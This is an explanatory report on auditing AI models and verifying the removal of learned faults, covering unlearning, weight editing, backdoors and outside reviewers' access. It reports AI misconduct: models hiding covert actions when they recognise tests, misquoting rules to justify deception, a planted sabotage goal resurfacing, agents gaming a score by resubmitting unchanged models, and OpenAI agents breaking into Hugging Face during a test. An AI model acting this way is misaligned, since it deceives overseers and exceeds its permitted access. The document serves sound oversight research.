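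The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. But some harmful effects could have been too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 1 of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 in every million attempts overall. In a very large training run, that might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

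An outsider could not judge this without knowing how much training OpenAI did, which the company treats as a trade secret. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The company answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to its account, but the reviewer wrote that the account still would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

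Outsiders had little chance of noticing the error. An earlier Redwood Research post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. Anthropic had exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same fault had affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller fault of the same kind.

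Redwood Research thought that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have exposed the larger fault. If 8% of the examples were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 4,000. The smaller fault affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. An automatic test could cover far more cases by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimated that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks.

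Neither post identifies who gave the graders access to the chains of thought or who approved it. Those names could be found in a record of changes to the training software, like the one programmers keep for ordinary code. Redwood Research guessed that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks at once and that nobody was directly responsible for keeping the reasoning hidden from the graders. If so, the record would show who made each mistake, but nobody would have had the job of stopping it.

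## Can a learned rule be removed, and can an outsider confirm that it is gone?

Suppose the benefits office accepts that its model counts address gaps against applicants, and wants to stop this. It could return to an earlier version, retrain on different files, fine-tune the present model, use a method designed to make it forget, or edit a few chosen weights. The options listed first change more of the model, but outsiders can usually confirm them more easily.

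### Going back to an earlier version

An office that has kept its old weights can restore them within a day at almost no cost. Restoring them discards every improvement made since, and removes the rule only if a later update introduced it. The benefits model learned the 30-day rule in its first round of fine-tuning, so the only earlier version without the rule is the general language model the office started from, which nobody has trained to decide claims.

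An outsider looking for evidence could ask for a hash of the weights now in use and compare it with the hash the office recorded for the old version. If she can't get both hashes, she could resend claims she tested before the update and compare the answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon complained that the model praised nearly everything they wrote, including bad plans. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because it had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users,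 neither of which measured flattery.

Outsiders could easily notice this fault and confirm that it was gone, because it appeared in ordinary conversations and users could compare examples. An applicant to the benefits office can't make such comparisons because she sees only her own refusal.

Users can also resist losing a model they know. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people protested, and some described the old model as a friend. OpenAI gave paying users access to it again within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Clerks may defend a familiar routine for similar reasons, and in both cases the people who would miss the old way are not necessarily the ones it harmed.

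### Training again without the data

The benefits office could also discard its fine-tuned model, remove the refusals with long gaps from the 50,000 files, and fine-tune the original model again. This would be fairly cheap. If the fault came from the supplier's earlier training, however, somebody would have to retrain the whole language model, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes this as often prohibitively expensive.

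If the office removed the refusals from the training data, the new model would have no examples of long gaps, so nobody could be sure how it would treat them. The office would do better to decide those claims again correctly and keep them in the data. Retraining would also change the answers to some borderline claims for reasons unrelated to gaps. To measure this chance variation, the office could train another model on the original files and count how many answers change.

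*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model resists learning material that its developers left out from the start. The researchers removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of several models, each with 6.9 billion weights. A program flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list. In one version, a second program then selected which of the flagged documents to drop from the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage.

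The filtered models contained little knowledge of the subject and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A retrained benefits model might likewise keep refusing people with gaps if the office's standing instructions were to look for them.

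An outsider could ask for the list of removed files and replay a random sample of the training steps, as in ReplayAudit. That would establish that the files were absent, but not that the remaining files contained no other trace of the rule, such as refusals of people with many addresses.

### Fine-tuning the rule away

Training the existing model further is usually quicker. The office would collect some claims with long gaps, have experienced staff decide them correctly, and fine-tune the model on the results. Fine-tuning may change other decisions too, so the office should also test claims without gaps. An outsider could ask for the new training files and for the model's answers, before and after fine-tuning, to matched claims with gaps of 29 and 31 days.

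If the answers to those claims now agree, the rule may be gone, or the model may still apply it to kinds of claims that the new files did not cover. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. A little more training can then revive those abilities.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviours in language models to test whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. According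 to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. An auditor who tried prompts close to the trigger could then see only good behaviour and wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

The experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* show that an AI agent can stop carrying out a planted behaviour while still recognising its trigger. The 30-day rule has no secret trigger, so it should be easier to train away, but good behaviour after fine-tuning is still weaker evidence of the rule's removal than it seems.

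### Training models not to deceive

The same difficulty affects one of the most closely studied attempts to train out a fault. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while pursuing others. The project measured something simpler, covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

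OpenAI taught its models o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception. Other researchers built more than 180 test situations, in 26 groups, separately from the training material so that the models could not simply repeat what they had practised.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
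| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations like those in ChatGPT | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The third result was measured differently, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. It is the closest to ordinary use, and the training only about halved the rate. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller there. A few serious failures also remained in the main tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that models sometimes cited the new rules correctly while breaking them, or misquoted them to justify deception.

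The falls in covert actions, including the one from 13% to 0.4%, may be partly due to the models becoming better at recognising tests and behaving well when they thought they were being observed. After the training, the models more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it would look the same from outside.

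To test how well the training held up, the researchers also gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor, then trained it not to scheme. According to The Decoder, the training suppressed the goal, but prompts designed to provoke the model brought it back. In another experiment, they continued training a model for performance alone after its safety training. Deceptive actions increased again, and the model referred to the rules less often. Developers routinely train their models further, so an outsider who has confirmed a repair would have to check it again after each update.

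### Repairs by automated researchers

Almost a year later, AI agents were devising such repairs themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, one at a time. The faults included flattery, deception, social bias and revealing private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one for about half an hour on a small open model, and shared the results.

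Each fault had three to five tests. On each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, found by multiplying them together and taking a root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, it would score √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while an ordinary average would be 50%. A method that closed none of the gap on one of the tests scored zero overall. This made it harder for the agents to succeed by concentrating on a single test.

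The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's result on another test that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen partly for their results on that test worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the faults in longer conversations run with the auditing tool Petri. None of the faults disappeared, and Chen and colleagues claim only to have mitigated them.

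They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the highest of about 150 somewhat noisy ones. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version's alignment score rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

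A developer could therefore soon produce many repairs, with little effort, for any fault it can measure. An outsider would need to know how the developer chose among them, because the best of 150 attempts may have scored well partly by luck. Another program flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score.

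Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks, which is where the anti-scheming training weakened. Their method also depends on good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on less measurable problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and leave developers falsely confident.

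### Making a model forget

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. One common method reverses ordinary training for that material while continuing it for everything else. The software adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

a × penalty on material to keep − penalty on material to forget

A larger value of a protects more of the model's other abilities but removes less of the unwanted material. Other methods scramble the activations that this material produces, or train the model to give uncertain predictions about it. All of these methods take much less computation than training a language model from scratch.

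In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of eight unlearning methods, using about 353,000 questions at varying distances from the biology they wanted a model to forget. With every method, the model lost the most accuracy on closely related subjects and less on distant ones. For example, removing knowledge of viruses might make a model worse at answering questions about allergies. The pattern was nearly the same in four different models, so it seems to come from the unlearning method. If the benefits model unlearned the 30-day rule, an auditor should look for damage first in decisions about other dates and addresses.

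Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether the material has really gone. They took a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the model could answer, the information must still have been in its weights. Their measure was:

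recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method tested. Most of the information was still in the model, though it had become harder to reach.

Newer methods have not solved this. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood later fine-tuning, and nearly all the removed knowledge returned after 200 training steps. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* notes that fine-tuning on unrelated material can also undo unlearning by accident. The benefits office might therefore bring back the 30-day rule while teaching its model a new claim form. An organisation that controls its model's weights can at least repeat the removal after each update, which *Gauss-Newton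 Unlearning for the LLM Era* found takes little compute.

### Moving the good behaviour to a new model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain part of the problem with an experiment on small language models. One model had learned English and Korean, and another only English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they then taught both models Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, so it had evidently kept some knowledge of Korean that its outputs did not show.

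The result was different when a new model with random weights learned from the outputs of the same English-only model, a method called distillation. The new model was about as slow to learn Korean as the one it had copied. When a new model instead imitated a bilingual model that had been through unlearning, it picked up Korean much more slowly than the bilingual model relearned it, so most of the unwanted ability had stayed in the old weights.

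Starting again from random weights costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly before the imitation began:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random numbers

Here α is the extent of the damage and β is the size of the random numbers. More damage makes the removal more lasting, but restoring the model's other abilities then takes more training. At its strongest, the method produced models that resisted relearning as well as models retrained without the data, and it used 60–80% as much computing as retraining. Most of these tests used very small models, and the one in the language experiment had about 100 million weights.

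To gather evidence on whether the 30-day rule is gone, an auditor could fine-tune a copy of the repaired benefits model on a few old refusals and measure how quickly the rule returns. She should compare the result with that of a similar model that never had the rule, because any capable model could learn such a simple rule fairly quickly. She would need permission to train the model's weights, or a supplier willing to run the test for her.

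### Editing chosen weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to change one fact at a time. They first looked for where a model with 1.5 billion weights retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, and then restored its original activations one position and layer at a time. Restoring the activations in certain middle layers at the end of the name did the most to recover the correct answer.

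They concluded that parts of these layers work like a lookup table. An activation that represents the subject, the key k, goes in. The layer multiplies it by a table of weights, W, and information about the subject comes out. To make the key return a new value, v, the method replaces W with W′:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current output. C summarises which inputs to the layer tend to occur in ordinary text, and the method uses it to change the outputs for common inputs as little as possible. The division ensures that the new output for k is exactly v. Mathematicians call this a rank-one edit because the formula changes every row of the table by a multiple of the same list of numbers.

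Suppose W and C are the same two-by-two table, which returns every input unchanged. The old fact has the key (1, 0), and its new value should be (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding it to the first column of W gives a new table with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
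| (0, 1), which has nothing in common with it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), which partly overlaps with it | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit works, and the output for the second input, (0, 1), stays the same. But the output for the third input, (1, 1), also changes, because that input contains the edited key. In a large model, most inputs overlap at least slightly with any key. Changing C can only redistribute the unwanted changes among inputs. If its two off-diagonal entries were 0.5, meaning that the two parts of the input often occur together, the edit would change the output for (1, 1) by half as much but would also change the output for (0, 1).

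Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that small overlaps can do serious harm. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A shift of 0.02 is trivial in a direction where activations normally measure about 10, but it is twice the normal size where they measure 0.01. Later layers may then receive input very different from what they usually get. Ren, Song and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it rests on simplifying assumptions.

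In one reasoning model, the rank-one method produced the right new answer for 36% of facts when edits were made one at a time, but only 1% after a long series of edits. After 100 edits, the model's accuracy on reasoning tests was also close to zero. A newer method, AlphaEdit, left reasoning nearly intact but got only 46% of the edited facts right after the full series. A simple alternative stored the new facts as text, looked up the relevant ones for each question and added them to the prompt. It reached 90% without changing any weights, but made answers somewhat slower.

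An edited model may also repeat a new fact without using it. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 283 recent findings about which of two cancer treatments worked better, using 12 methods that included weight editing, further training and looking up text. Most methods let the models answer the original question and reworded versions of it. The models did less well when the question named the treatments in reverse order. No method meaningfully improved the models' answers when they had to compare treatments in their own words or recommend one.

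The benefits model might therefore state correctly that gaps do not count and still refuse the next applicant who has one. The rule is also harder to edit than a fact about the Space Needle, because it has no name to use as the key. An outsider could ask for a list of the changed weights, which may be short enough to read when a language model has repaired a small network. In a large model, she could learn little from the list about the effects of the changes, so she should also ask for the model to be tested on many kinds of claim after the latest edit.

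### Can an outsider detect a false claim of removal?

Most checks on unlearning use only the model's outputs, which the organisation being checked supplies. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested whether a dishonest provider could pass these checks without removing anything from the model's internal processing. They either changed only the final stage of an image classifier, or intercepted questions about the examples in the removal request and substituted suitable answers. These tricks succeeded about 97% of the time.

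They then developed a check that compares activations in the original and changed models using four measures, including how far the activations for an image have moved and whether the same images still produce similar activations. Any retraining changes activations somewhat, so the check compares images that the provider should have removed with similar images that it should have kept. It also shuffles images between the two groups many times to find out how large a difference could arise by chance. The provider's claim passes only if at least two of the four measures show a larger difference than chance would explain.

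The new check was right in 98.9% of cases when the request covered a whole class of images, and in 94.9% when it covered selected images. It rejected more than 99% of false claims. But the auditor needs both versions of the model and unfalsified reports of their activations. Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers, where the request named particular images or classes. It is less clear how to apply the check to a rule that a language model learned from thousands of files.

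Involving the outsider earlier could help. *TrustErase* (2026) proposes having a verification authority do the initial training and give providers secret keys, or "passports", to use when running the model. After a removal request, the authority checks that the provider is using the right passport and that the model behaves as it should. This requires everyone to trust the authority before training starts, and the benefits office's applicants never had such an authority.

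### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model, which avoids having to check what has been removed from it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this several times. In 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and the pictures from closed accounts.

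The FTC made similar orders in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete images from the system and anything they had developed from those images.

Deleting a model removes all its useful abilities along with the unlawful one, so it is a heavy penalty for a company whose product is the model. But a deletion order is simple to write, and nobody has to find the rule inside the weights. The Everalbum order required the company to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The FTC could ask for further compliance reports, but no test of a model can establish that its owner has kept no copy, so the order works mainly because lying about the deletion is a crime.

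### Copies and descendants

Once a model's weights are published, even a developer who honestly removes a rule changes only their own copy. O'Brien and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which states that nobody can withdraw all copies of a model once the public can download it. The developer can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to adopt it. A benefits office could keep using the faulty version for years without knowing a correction existed.

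A model's habits can also pass to other models that learn from its outputs. If a supplier trained a smaller model on the benefits model's refusals, the smaller model would probably learn the 30-day rule. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, found that traits can pass on even when the outputs have no visible connection to them. The researchers gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Filtering the lists for suspicious numbers did not prevent this.

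The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different original models. This fits Lee and colleagues' result, in which a student that started from random weights did not acquire the unwanted ability. An auditor who finds a fault in one model should therefore ask which other models were trained on its outputs, and whether they started from the same weights. The outputs may not show either, so she would need the developers' training records.

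It is unclear whether an order to delete a model built from unlawful data would cover a second model trained only on the first one's answers. If the order did not cover it, the benefits office could truthfully swear that it had deleted its model while the supplier's smaller model kept refusing people with a 45-day gap.

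## How much access do outside reviewers need, and how much do they get?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can find the benefits model's 30-day rule with matched claims, without seeing the weights, as long as the answers she gets really come from the model. But she wouldn't learn where the rule came from, or whether anyone at the model's supplier already knew about it.

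Developers have several reasons for refusing deeper access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention trade secrets and privacy, and point out that even ordinary queries carry some risk, because people have used them to work out properties of a model, recover text from its training data and train cheaper imitations. Developers also worry that reviewers who work on site could take what they learn to a competitor.

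Outside access also raises security concerns. OpenAI has described incidents in cybersecurity tests that two outside organisations ran on its models. The UK's AI Security Institute had given the models internet access to make its test realistic, while the testing company Irregular had meant to keep its test offline but set it up wrongly. However, keeping outsiders away would not have prevented a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because OpenAI's agents broke in during one of OpenAI's own tests in July 2026.

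In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on reducing covert actions, calls for white-box access to keep up with models that might hide what they are doing. It accepts that black-box tests have been useful for a first assessment before release.

### Access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much each kind of resource helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, which they called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied three things:

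- how far into the model the probe could see, from the final answer alone to all the hidden layers, which are the layers of activations between input and output
- how many queries the auditor could make
- how many weights the probe had, which stood for the auditor's computing power.

The researchers ran every combination of access and queries 64 times with different random choices, then drew contour lines through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If one line passes through both "little access, many queries" and "much access, few queries", an auditor who cannot get much access can ask for more queries instead.

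The reviewers' first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the benefits model, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points took about 360 model answers per group, and seeing the weights would hardly have helped.

The experiment gave much the same result. The researchers trained 1,650 small networks on invented data and let the probe make between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

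### Detecting falsified answers

For the other two tasks, the researchers measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose an auditor's tool gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a false and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

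How many honest answers the auditor wrongly challenges depends on the threshold she chooses, so she can't work it out from the AUROC alone. If she challenges every answer that scores above 0.35, she catches both false answers but also challenges one honest one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 avoids that mistake but misses one of the false answers.

In the second task, the developer sometimes responded to a query with the model's answer to a different input. When the auditor sent a claim with a 45-day gap, for example, the benefits supplier could secretly shorten the gap and then truthfully report that the model's answer was "grant". To make each substitute hard to spot, the researchers chose the nearest input to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

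With only the final answer as input, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. "Grant" is an ordinary answer, and the probe could identify it as wrong only with prior information about how the model behaved. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried details of the input that later layers had lost.

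These gains raise the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes very small probes and probes trained on a single query per network. Adding queries helped up to about 100 per network, but mainly when the probe had access to more than the final answer. An auditor who sees only final answers therefore cannot make up for the missing access by asking more questions.

The imaginary developer in this experiment was also fairly careless, since it handed over the real activations for the substitute input. A more determined developer could forge those too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing one answer, but the auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to catch it. She could avoid the problem by running a verified copy of the model herself.

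### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The researchers took conversations from an existing collection. In each conversation, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe could read the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

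| AUROC for lies, on average | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given 100 conversations and one of the model's hidden layers did slightly better than one given 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. So a developer reluctant to open up the whole model could offer a single layer, and an auditor looking for this kind of lie would lose little.

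The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. With the text of the reply alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. With Mistral, more data could also make up for missing layers. A rule that sets one level of access for every model could therefore give reviewers more access than they need for some models and too little for others.

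The results were much worse for kinds of lies the probe was not trained on. In one test, a model denied knowing something after a user who wanted the information had stated a harmful purpose. In another, under similar pressure, it chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the changed answers, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

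More training data made these results slightly worse on average, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason. An auditor who had tested her lie detector only on instructed lies could easily trust it too much. Nobody told the benefits model to hide the 30-day rule, so if its explanations are false, they are probably false in a way that the detector was never trained or tested on.

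The study covers only three tasks, and the first two used tiny networks with five inputs. The main charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen on the test data, so an auditor who trained one probe would probably do a little worse than the charts show. But better methods might achieve more with the same resources. The study also left out access to training data, internal documents, logs and conversations with staff. Access to training data seemed to matter a great deal in the 2025 auditing game, and the disputes between reviewers and developers in 2026 were largely about these kinds of access.

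### What reviewers got in 2026

Developers used to bring in outside reviewers mainly when a model was nearly ready for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms OpenAI offered at that stage. Reviewers received early versions of models, and some could read the chain of thought. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so reviewers needed permission to publish much of their evidence.

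In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, piloted a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

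The companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the final report. METR considered this a real improvement on some earlier agreements. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could also withdraw at any point before approving the use of their information, and METR would not disclose that they had taken part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

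The break-in at Hugging Face led to a more urgent review. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that two reviewers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices. They had to answer seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had defined. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repetition. Goyal and colleagues pointed out that the reviewers also could not query the main model involved.

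OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Divided equally, the records came to about 72 per person per day, and each was extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More time or more people would probably have helped the investigators more than additional records.

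The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, once to clarify how it had put the data together and once to provide a fuller set of records after they had complained of gaps. OpenAI also limited their public report to 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report contained over 100, so they paraphrased others in the public one. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

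A second review at OpenAI overlapped with this one. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building.

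The reviewers found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood Research have not checked the repairs, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's word.

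### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it called embedded assessments. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works temporarily inside a developer's premises or systems under agreed terms. The company linked the agreements to the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work against its developer's controls:

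- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, for this work, Apollo can see the relevant code and training data, intermediate versions of the models, and the results of reward-based training, along with the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

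Apollo will publish two reports. Under conditions quoted in the newsletter thezvi, it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. An engineer's informal remark could therefore still guide Apollo's investigation, even if Apollo can't publish it.

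METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run so far. It can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. A second METR review, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own safety tests are good enough. It cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer study in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence the decision to release a model.

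Goodfire, which specialises in examining models' internals, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. That sounds more like technical help than an audit.

The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the three earlier reviews.

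| | METR's risk report | Hugging Face investigation | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 February to 16 March | Six days | 21 July to 11 August | Four months |
| Access | Best internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Messages and records of the agents, but not the main model | Internal code and documents | Relevant code, training data, rewards and model versions |
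| Questions | METR's assessment of the risk from internal agents | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | Four claims, agreed with OpenAI |
| Contact with staff | Company staff helped METR develop the process | OpenAI staff answered questions | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Companies could redact their information or leave silently | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
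| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | METR's standard policy is to take none | OpenAI's 2025 policy offers payment, which reviewers can decline |

### Less than an employee would have

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". His critics think the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the reviewers had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. None of the four could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another.

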